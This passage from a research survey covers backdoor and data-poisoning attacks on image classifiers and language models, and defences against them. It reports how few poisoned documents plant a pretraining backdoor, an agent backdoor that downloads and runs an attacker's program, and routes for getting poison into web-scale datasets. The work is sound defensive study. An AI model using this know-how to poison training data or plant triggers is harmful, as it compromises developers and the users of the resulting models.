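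Weng, Lee and Wu found the opposite in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020). They stamped a visible sticker on correctly labelled pictures of the target class, without making the pictures harder to classify. Adversarial training raised the attack success rate from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet, and lowered clean accuracy by about 11 and 17 points respectively. When they stamped only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, adversarial training raised the success rate from 15.2% to 88.9%.

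Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features each kind of model uses. Adversarial training discourages a model from relying on non-robust features. Weng and colleagues mapped which pixels affected the predictions and found that the robust model relied more on shapes that people recognise. A sticker is also a robust feature, and it predicts the target label. NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, suggested in its meta-review that the real finding was that robust models pick up triggers more readily when the poisoned samples have correct labels. That is a narrower claim than a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness.

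### Why the results conflict

The logistic classifier from earlier shows how both results can be true. It scores a picture by a weighted sum of its values, so an adversary who may change each value by up to ε can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Suppose a trigger changes each of its values by a, and the model uses it to add S to the score for "cat". The weights on those values must add up to at least S/a, so the adversary can take away at least εS/a. The share of the trigger's effect that the adversary can cancel is therefore at least

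ε/a

With a bound of 8 levels, a trigger that changes values by 8 levels or less is useless to the model. A 16-level trigger loses half its effect, and a sticker that changes values by 200 levels loses only 4%. Faint natural patterns that help to identify a cat also become less useful, so the model is less sure of each cat picture. By the 1 − p rule, a visible trigger then gains more weight.

Weng and colleagues also tried a trigger that removes the blue from a small region. They class it as non-robust because people hardly notice it. Adversarial training raised this trigger's success rate too, from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10. This may be because setting a blue value to zero can change it by far more than 8 levels, even when the change looks subtle.

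A deep network is less predictable than this classifier, but results on CIFAR-10 mostly follow the same pattern. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tested several kinds of trigger and several kinds of adversarial training. The table combines some of their results with results from the other two groups.

| Attack | Bound used in training | Attack success rate, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
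|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger (Souri and colleagues) | 4/255 | 85.27% → 52.83% | 92.16% → 88.63% |
| Hidden trigger (Gao and colleagues) | 8/255 | 48.68% → 2.49% | 94.50% → 84.76% |
| Image blended over the whole picture, false labels (Gao and colleagues) | 4/255 | 98.47% → 4.56% | 94.50% → 87.17% |
| Visible sticker, correct labels (Weng and colleagues) | 8/255 | 64.1% → 99.9% | 90.0% → 79.3% |

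In both hidden-trigger experiments, the poisoned samples differed from the originals by at most 16/255. Training with a bound of 8/255 nearly eliminated the backdoor, while training with a bound of 4/255 left it more than half as successful as before. The different bounds probably explain part of this gap, but Gao and colleagues also started from a weaker attack.

Gao and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defence and computed the poisoned samples on a surrogate model that was itself adversarially trained. The attack failed, which is more convincing evidence for the defence than the failure of an unprepared attacker would be. But they suspect it failed because the nested optimisation problem is so hard to solve, and an attack with a better solution method might succeed.

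Experiments confirmed that adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor planted with patches on correctly labelled pictures. As the perturbation bound rose to 12/255, the attack success rate climbed to 100% and clean accuracy fell to about 80%. At 16/255 the backdoor nearly disappeared, which the simple calculation does not explain, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

A different kind of adversarial training worked far better against patch triggers. Gao and colleagues let the adversary shift pixels to slightly different positions instead of changing their values, which distorts the shape of a patch. The patch attack then succeeded 3.03% of the time, at 84.21% clean accuracy. With random shifts that lowered accuracy by the same amount, the attack succeeded 44.98% of the time, so the search for the worst shift matters. This training did little against the trigger image blended over the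 whole picture, and that attack still succeeded about 80% of the time.

An owner does not know which kind of trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined pixel shifts with changes of up to 2/255. Against this combination, seven attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 2.44% of the time on average, and none exceeded 6%. The success rate of Turner and colleagues' hard samples fell from 88.64% to 0.18%. But average clean accuracy also fell, from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 75.89% to 56.18%, and one trigger still worked 22.88% of the time. None of the seven attacks used a hidden trigger or a trigger fitted to the target class, as *NARCISSUS* does.

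The type of trigger and the size of the bound therefore account for most of the conflict. However, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) still repeats the general warning, summarising later experiments as showing that models trained to resist certain adversarial attacks may become easier to backdoor.

Adversarial training also does not reliably protect against natural triggers, which exist without poisoning. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* describes a search for them in adversarially trained ImageNet models. One kind of trigger worked 20% of the time on a model trained with an ℓ2 bound of 1.0, but 60% of the time on one trained with a bound of 3.0.

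### Simulating the poisoner during training

Ordinary adversarial training prepares a model for altered test pictures. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted it to prepare the model for altered training pictures. For each small batch of training data, their program does the following:

1. It splits the batch at random into pictures to poison and pictures to use as targets.
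2. It picks a false label for the targets.
3. It runs a poisoning attack on the first group, making faint changes that would push the model towards the false label.
4. It trains the model on both groups with their original labels.

The defender trains the model on simulated poisons together with the pictures they are meant to corrupt, so that it learns to classify both correctly. The defender doesn't need trusted data or knowledge of the real trigger, but must choose a perturbation bound and an attack to simulate.

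Geiping and colleagues tested this on the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues, with a victim who retrained only the last layer of a network. The attack succeeded 55.59% of the time without a defence. Simulating the same attack during training reduced this to 24.78%, and simulating gradient matching, a stronger attack, reduced it to 3.32%.

The drawbacks of this defence are clearest in its results against a targeted attack, which uses no trigger. Clean accuracy was 91.97% with no defence, 88.64% with this defence, and 77.80% with ordinary adversarial training at 8/255. The attack succeeded in 2 of 20 trials (10%) against this defence and 1 of 20 (5%) against ordinary adversarial training, a difference of only one trial. Training took about 40 minutes instead of 8.

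Someone who publishes a network trained to resist poisoning could protect some of the users who later retrain only its last layer. When Geiping and colleagues trained the base network with their method and then retrained the last layer in the ordinary way on poisoned data, the same attack succeeded in 20% of trials instead of 100%.

Large patches are harder to simulate. Geiping and colleagues stamped a four-by-four-pixel patch of either random noise or the Firefox logo on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, then tried several ways of adding simulated patches during training. Patches optimised to do the most damage barely helped, and patches of random noise helped mainly against the noise trigger. Patches cut from other training pictures worked best. They reduced the attack's success rate from 69.89% to 25.80% for the noise trigger and from 79.68% to 25.62% for the logo, and clean accuracy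 stayed above 91%.

### Data augmentation

Data augmentation means training a model on altered copies of pictures so that it generalises better, and pasting part of one picture onto another is already a common form of it. Geiping and colleagues point out that several augmentations simulate simple poisoning attacks. Mixup, which blends two pictures, resembles an attack that overlays a faint image, and covering part of a picture with a grey square resembles an attack that adds a patch.

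This also suggests why augmentation protects against some attacks better than others. When Souri and colleagues tested mixup against their hidden-trigger attack, the attack still succeeded 69.75% of the time. Mixup lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, but it did little to stop the attack. Their poisoned samples contain no patch or overlaid image, and they had already allowed for ordinary augmentation when they computed the changes.

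An attacker who knows the augmentation can also design a trigger to survive it. Random flips and crops disabled the one-corner trigger of Turner and colleagues but strengthened their four-corner version. A left-right flip moves a one-corner trigger to the opposite side, and a crop can cut part of it off. If the trigger is in all four corners and the right side mirrors the left, a flip leaves it unchanged and a two-pixel crop cannot remove every copy. Turner and colleagues tested this on only one target class, frogs.

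In *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared many more transformations, including rotation, blurring, noise and colour changes. They applied each to pictures with the trigger to see whether a backdoored model still put them in the target class. The results varied widely among three attacks, and no single transformation stopped them all. Cropping to half the picture and flipping it vertically worked well, but vertical flips also produce pictures of upside-down animals, which the model may never need to recognise.

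### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of a computation. Its inventors wanted to protect privacy, but the same limit applies to a poisoned sample. In the usual version for neural networks, the program computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each of the B samples in a batch and updates the parameters by

θ ← θ − (η/B) [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + random noise ]

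where η is the step size. The factor min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) is the clipping. It leaves short gradients alone and shrinks any gradient longer than C to length C. If C is 1, a picture with a gradient of length 20 has its influence cut twentyfold. No sample can then move the parameters by more than ηC/B in one step, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether the sample was there at all.

The attack by Souri and colleagues gains an advantage by altering pictures with unusually large gradients, and clipping removes that advantage. But clipping does not change a gradient's direction, so hundreds of poisoned pictures can still move the model's weights in the same direction, while the random noise partly cancels out over many steps.

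The formal guarantee of differential privacy weakens quickly as the number of altered samples grows. In its simplest form, it ensures that changing one sample multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^b, where a smaller b means stronger protection. Changing k samples can multiply it by up to e^(kb). Suppose b is 0.1 and a model trained on clean data has a 1% chance of responding to the trigger. One altered sample can raise this to at most about 1.1%, and 25 can raise it to at most about 12%. With 500 samples the factor is e⁵⁰, so the guarantee no longer limits the probability.

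In the 2021 test by Souri and colleagues, private training left the attack with a success rate of 13.14% but reduced clean accuracy to 70%, a loss few owners would accept. The benefit did not carry over to visible triggers. Gao and colleagues found an average success rate of 75.51% across their seven attacks at about the same clean accuracy, with rates ranging from 4.13% for one random patch to 99.92% for one blended pattern. In experiments by Geiping and colleagues, private training lowered success for the noise patch from 69.89% to 50.24% but raised it for the Firefox logo from 79.68% to 94.40%.

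Clipping and noise may keep a model from learning rare, subtle features but still let it learn a conspicuous one that appears in thousands of pictures. They would then protect against hidden triggers but make the model more vulnerable to logos used as triggers, much as adversarial training does.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

In 2021, Levine and Feizi proposed a training method designed to limit a poisoner's influence. The owner divides the training data into parts that do not overlap, trains a separate model on each part, and classifies each input by a vote of the models. A poisoned sample can affect only the models whose training data it changes.

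Suppose an owner trains 250 models, and for one picture 140 vote "dog", 80 vote "cat" and 30 vote for other classes. Each vote that moves from "dog" to "cat" narrows the gap of 60 by two. After 29 such changes, "dog" still wins by 111 to 109. The thirtieth produces a tie, so overturning the result takes at least 30 changed votes.

The number of altered samples this method can withstand depends on how the owner assigns samples to parts. If the assignment is fixed in advance, for example by file number, an altered picture stays in its part and can change only one vote, so the result holds against 29 altered pictures. If the owner assigns each picture by a hash of its contents, altering it may move it to another part. This can change two votes, that of the model that loses the original and that of the model that gains the altered version, so the result holds against only 14.

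The certificate applies to one particular input, which may contain the trigger. Suppose the 140-to-80 vote was on a photograph of a dog with the attacker's patch. If the attacker altered at most 29 pictures and the assignment stayed fixed, models trained on the unaltered data would also have chosen "dog". This holds whatever the patch looks like and however the poisoned samples were made, so the certificate covers hidden triggers too.

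A certificate for a photograph without the patch does not cover the same photograph with the patch, because the models may vote quite differently on the two. A certificate means that poisoning did not change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. A trigger that already fools models trained on clean data would still fool these models.

*NARCISSUS* used 25 altered pictures, and the fixed assignment would protect the 140-to-80 result against that many. Souri and colleagues used 500, which could reach all 250 parts, so the assignment would guarantee nothing. Their attack might still fail, because the certificate assumes the worst case, in which one altered picture is enough to control a model.

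Accuracy suffers because each model sees little data. Dividing the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10 into 250 parts leaves 200 pictures for each model, or about 20 per class. If only ten pictures in the dataset show a cat from behind, at least 240 of the 250 models never see one, and the vote will probably misclassify such cats. Khaddaj and colleagues argue more generally that the method assumes common features are enough for good accuracy, but many features that matter appear in only a few examples. They conclude that it can certify resistance to only a limited number of poisoned samples while keeping competitive accuracy. Using fewer parts makes each model better but leaves fewer votes, which lowers the largest possible margin.

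### Repairing a trained model

An owner who has a suspect model can try to remove the backdoor without retraining from scratch. The simplest method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on pictures the owner trusts. Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on trusted pictures, on the theory that the backdoor uses them. Owners often combine the two, since fine-tuning can restore some of the accuracy lost to pruning.

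In the 2022 comparison by Gao and colleagues, seven attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 79.00% of the time on average after pruning alone, with clean accuracy at 92.17%. Neural attention distillation, a more elaborate form of fine-tuning, reduced the average success rate to 7.77%, with clean accuracy at 88.20%. It fine-tunes one copy of the model on trusted pictures, then trains the suspect model to match the copy's internal activations. On average it lost about half as much accuracy as the combined adversarial training, but it needs trusted data.

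Pruning and distillation both stopped Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack almost completely. In that test, pruning lowered accuracy from 94.47% to 85.46%, and distillation lowered it to 79.81%. The repairs that Lukas and Kerschbaum tested in 2023 lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

The hidden trigger of Souri and colleagues was much harder to remove by pruning. The pruning method first removes the neurons that cause the most errors when slightly disturbed. Lowering the attack's success rate to 17.77% required pruning until the model classified only 50.47% of clean pictures correctly. This is probably because the backdoor shares neurons with ordinary recognition, so removing one damages the other.

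Unlearning trains the model to forget what it has learned. One version, anti-backdoor learning, picks out suspicious samples by how their loss behaves early in training, then adjusts the model to do worse on them. It depends on finding the right samples. When Gao and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, the success rate after unlearning ranged from 0% to 98.83%, depending on the attack. Against the hidden trigger, the attack still succeeded 59.51% of the time after 20 passes of unlearning, and clean accuracy had fallen to 64.55%.

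Another version starts from the pattern that Neural Cleanse recovers for the suspected class. The owner adds this pattern to pictures from every class and fine-tunes the model on them with their correct labels. This is adversarial training against a single known change. Weng and colleagues reported that it reduced the success rate of a sticker backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 0.1%, but that a more complex watermark still succeeded 39.3% of the time. The method is unlikely to help much when Neural Cleanse misses the backdoor, as it did with the hidden trigger.

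The same repair worked better on models that had gone through adversarial training. For the complex watermark, it reduced the attack's success rate from 92.7% to 1.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.7% to 4.0% on ImageNet. The comparison is imperfect because the adversarially trained models had learned from correctly labelled poisons and the ordinary models from mislabelled ones. The results still suggest that an owner who uses adversarial training against faint perturbations should also search the finished model for visible triggers, which that training may have strengthened.

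## What carries over to language models and web-scale data

Most measurements of subtly poisoned samples come from small image classifiers, many trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. A large language model learns from text instead of images, and most of that text comes from web pages that nobody at the developer has read. Both differences affect what an attacker can do and what a reviewer can find.

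### Text cannot change by a few levels

The perturbation bound used for images has no exact counterpart in text. A pixel value can change from 120 to 124 without anyone noticing, but a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and a token can't be changed slightly. An attacker has to add, remove or replace whole characters or words, and a reader can see the result. A poisoned document can still look ordinary, but only in the sense that someone might plausibly have written it.

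In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The next token serves as the label, and nobody assigns labels separately, so the distinction between clean-label and dirty-label attacks also mostly disappears.

Attackers also have less need to be subtle. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that web-scale datasets are too large for people to curate, so poisoned samples don't have to escape human notice.

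### The 250-document study

Earlier work on poisoning language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead. The researchers came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

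The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and then a long run of random tokens. Anyone who opened one would see nonsense, so the alterations were not slight. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this crude behaviour, which does little harm, because they could measure it during pretraining.

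They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable text is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens) )

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 equally likely ones. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 100 documents they saw no success. With 250, the attack worked on models of every size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

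The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked about equally well even though the poisoned share fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. The result also held when the researchers gave the two smaller models half or twice as much clean text. Most of the image experiments varied the number of poisoned pictures in a dataset of fixed size, which also changed their share, so those experiments could not separate the two effects.

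The 1 − p rule suggests why the number of poisoned documents might matter more than their share of the data. Until the model has learned the trigger, it gives each random token a very low probability, so every poisoned document produces a large gradient. Clean documents do not contain the trigger, so adding more of them gives the model no evidence against what it has learned. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by the extra clean text.

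Further training on clean data can still weaken a backdoor. The researchers took a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. When they continued training on clean text alone, the success rate declined slowly, and the speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned samples into the data.

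The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. For a given number of poisoned samples, increasing the harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference to the attack's success.

### From gibberish to harmful actions

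The figure of 250 poisoned documents applies to one simple behaviour, producing gibberish. Anthropic limited its summary of the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic fine-tuning, and left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data.

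*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both open questions. Two of the 2025 researchers also worked on it, so it is a follow-up rather than an independent replication. The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained each on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

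When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, the backdoor survived every later stage of training. With an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters. The rates for a single attempt are lower. The agents behaved normally on ordinary requests, and their scores on standard tests matched those of unpoisoned models.

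A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant roughly 500,000 documents, two thousand times as many as in the gibberish attack. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts with the rare-string trigger. The agent issued the command on 0.8% of the requests at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, and on 1.4% with only 2,500 poisoned documents. Each figure comes from one training run, and the researchers attribute the higher rate with fewer documents to chance. This more dangerous behaviour was therefore rare even with ten times the number of documents that reliably produced gibberish. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters for such behaviour.

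The attack worked better on larger models. With the file-path trigger, its success rate rose from 13.1% on the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% on larger ones. In contrast, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that less of the effect of a different kind of poisoning remained in their largest model than in their smallest after clean fine-tuning. The poison was text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a rate of 0.1%, it raised the preference for the favoured company by about 19 points in both the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, and the largest, with 1.3 billion. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest.

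The poison in the second study had no trigger, which may explain the difference. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can change how a model answers ordinary questions about companies, but it doesn't train the model to ignore a trigger that never appears in those conversations. The two studies also used different training methods and mostly different model sizes, so neither establishes how a much larger model would behave.

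*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies the effect of scale mathematically, using gibberish and language switching as test cases. Its scaling plots show performance on clean text, so they are not evidence for or against the finding about how many documents it takes to plant a trigger.

### Looking for 250 documents among 100 million

Suppose a developer has 100 million documents and an attacker has added 250. The poisoned share is

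250 / 100,000,000 = 2.5 in a million

In a corpus of about 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, a filter that catches every poisoned document but wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones would flag about 100,000 clean documents. About one flagged document in 400 would be poisoned. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flagged document would need about 1,670 hours, or about 42 weeks at 40 hours a week. To flag no more clean documents than poisoned ones, the filter could wrongly flag at most 2.5 per million clean documents.

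Deleting everything the filter flags would remove only 0.1% of the data, but the filter would still have to find most of the poisoned documents. In the 2025 experiments, attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed and those with 250 succeeded, so a filter would have to remove at least 150 of the 250, or 60%, to get down to 100. If the attacker had planted 2,500, the filter would have to remove 96%. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly all poisoned documents.

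A filter would probably catch the gibberish documents, which look nothing like normal writing. The documents in the 2026 agent study read like ordinary technical prose, so there is much less for a filter to detect. Searching the training text for the trigger can also fail. Souly and colleagues cite work by Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who taught a language model to respond to secret prompts that appeared nowhere in its training text. This is the nearest equivalent in text to a hidden trigger.

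### Whether outsiders can alter the data

Experiments on poisoning usually start with the poisoned samples already in the dataset. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues studied whether an outsider could insert them, and identified two weaknesses in how people distribute web-scale data.

The first attack affects image datasets that consist of captions and web links. Each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the maintainers first looked at them. In the meantime some web addresses expire, and whoever buys one decides what picture the next user receives. For each of ten datasets, the researchers estimated that controlling at least 0.01% of the pictures would cost no more than $60 a year. They bought some of the addresses, served no pictures from them, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

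The second attack affects datasets built from periodic copies of websites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo a malicious edit quickly, but if the site is copied first, the edit stays in the dataset. Carlini and colleagues estimated that edits timed this way could reach 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. They call such a large attack unlikely in practice because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusers.

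To test whether controlling so little of the data would matter, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of a dataset of about 400 million, left the captions unchanged, and trained an image-text model on it. In 60% of the trials, the model misclassified a picture they had chosen in advance. This was a targeted attack without a trigger. Because the researchers replaced whole pictures, the result shows that access to a small part of the data can be enough for an attack, but not whether faint changes to the pictures would be.

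They checked two of the datasets for signs of such an attack and found none. They also warned the maintainers. Six of the datasets now come with hashes of their images, which the most widely used download program can check. But three datasets released after the warning did not include hashes.

Strict checking also excludes many pictures that are still available. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had resized, re-encoded or otherwise changed the other 1.8 million. A user who required a match would lose all of these, though nearly all were presumably harmless.

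For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed holding each copy for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. They estimated that editors would catch 90% of malicious edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes.

Language models train mostly on much broader collections of web pages, which have no trusted editors at all. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that a stranger adds to a page's comment section would end up in such a dataset. They posted nothing on real websites, but replaced comments in stored copies of pages and ran these through the public filtering software for one dataset. The estimate is a product of three probabilities:

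| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment is still there after software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters for quality and language | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation. That rate may be too high, because many websites block automated comments in ways that a stored page does not show, and other developers filter differently.

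Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs. The documents in the 250-document study might therefore never reach a model trained on rewritten text, but a poisoned document with false claims in plain sentences often would. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers filter comments separately from a page's main text and treat text added between two crawls of the same page as riskier.

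### Faint changes in image generators

When a model learns from pictures and captions, its training data can again be altered through small pixel changes, which text does not allow. The best-known use is defensive: Nightshade (2024) is a tool for artists who object to companies training image generators on their work. It alters a picture slightly before the artist publishes it, so that a generator trained on many such pictures learns the wrong meaning for a word.

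*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how Nightshade works. The tool first generates a picture of another subject, such as a cat, and then changes the artist's picture of a dog so that a model represents it much like the cat. The 2019 hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues matched representations in almost the same way, but Nightshade plants no secret trigger. Anyone who asks the trained generator for a dog may get something else, so the developer can notice the damage. Nightshade depends on this to work as a deterrent.

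A few dozen pictures may be enough because many subjects appear rarely even in a huge dataset. If 500 of 100 million pictures show a particular breed of dog, 50 altered ones make up 0.00005% of the dataset but 10% of the pictures of that breed. The share within the breed should matter more than the share of altered documents did in the 250-document study, because the model learns the correct meaning from clean pictures of the breed, whereas clean documents don't contain the secret trigger. The damage can also spread to related words, from "dog" to "puppy" or "wolf", because the model represents them similarly.

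Nightshade has had mixed results against models newer than its first targets. Many image generators use an encoder to compress each picture into a smaller representation, and Nightshade's changes work by making the encoder produce a misleading representation. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes fine-tuning an existing generator on 10,000 pictures, some altered by Nightshade. With the standard encoder, the attack worked even when the proportion of altered pictures was low. It had no effect on the generator when the researchers used an encoder they had trained to resist small changes.

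A developer can also try to clean the pictures first. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes prompting ordinary image-editing models, including a commercial one, to remove the noise from protected pictures. These models compress a picture to its visually important features and rebuild it from them, which tends to discard faint perturbations. This is a reason to doubt protections that rely on faint changes, but how well the method works against Nightshade depends on how much of Nightshade's perturbation survives the rebuilding.

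Artists can therefore expect their altered pictures to have some effect when a developer fine-tunes a standard generator on a small collection without cleaning it. The 2025 test is weak evidence about a large commercial generator trained from scratch, because its developer may use a different encoder, clean the data and have many more unaltered pictures of each subject.

### Training pictures made by a generator

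Developers with few photographs sometimes use an image generator to make variations of them, a practice called generative data augmentation. This gives an attacker another place to plant a backdoor. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* tests such attacks on six small datasets, with four generated pictures added for each original. The poisoned pictures made up 20% of the target class and kept their correct labels.

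Existing faint triggers mostly did badly when added to generated pictures. COMBAT, whose trigger comes from a trained generator network, succeeded 22.70% of the time on average with original photographs and 7.86% with generated pictures. NARCISSUS's average success rate fell from 25.31% to 18.35%.

The researchers attribute this to how confident a clean model remains in the correct class after the trigger is added to a picture of that class. By the 1 − p rule, the more confident the model already is, the less it learns the trigger. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, average confidence was 0.33 for original pictures and 0.45 for generated ones, which fits the explanation. On a dataset of pets, though, confidence barely changed, from 0.29 to 0.30, while COMBAT's success rate fell from 18.08% to 4.40%, so something else must also be weakening the triggers.

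Their own attack alters a picture inside the generator, while it is still being created, and the remaining steps blend the change into the result. The trigger does not have to survive augmentation, because the attacker plants it during that process. The attack succeeded 71.74% of the time on average, ranging from 39.91% on a dataset with 196 types of car to 98.27% on a small sample of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed.

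The comparison with older attacks is less impressive than it looks, because those attacks were tested far from the conditions that suited them. *NARCISSUS* succeeded only 6.93% of the time on the small CIFAR-10 sample, compared with over 97% on the full dataset in its inventors' tests. The small sample had only 100 original pictures per class, and the researchers say they tuned every older attack to keep its trigger invisible.

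The defence Neural Cleanse did not flag models backdoored by the new attack on any of the three datasets tested. A second defence, which uses a diffusion model to strip triggers from the training pictures, lowered the attack's success rate by 16 to 21 percentage points, but the attack still worked at least half the time.

This attacker has to control the generation step, which people who contribute photographs normally don't control. The risk is greatest for a developer who buys generated pictures or sends photographs to an outside service for augmentation. A developer who runs a trusted generator on vetted photographs keeps this attacker out, and can record which generator made each picture with its other records of origin.
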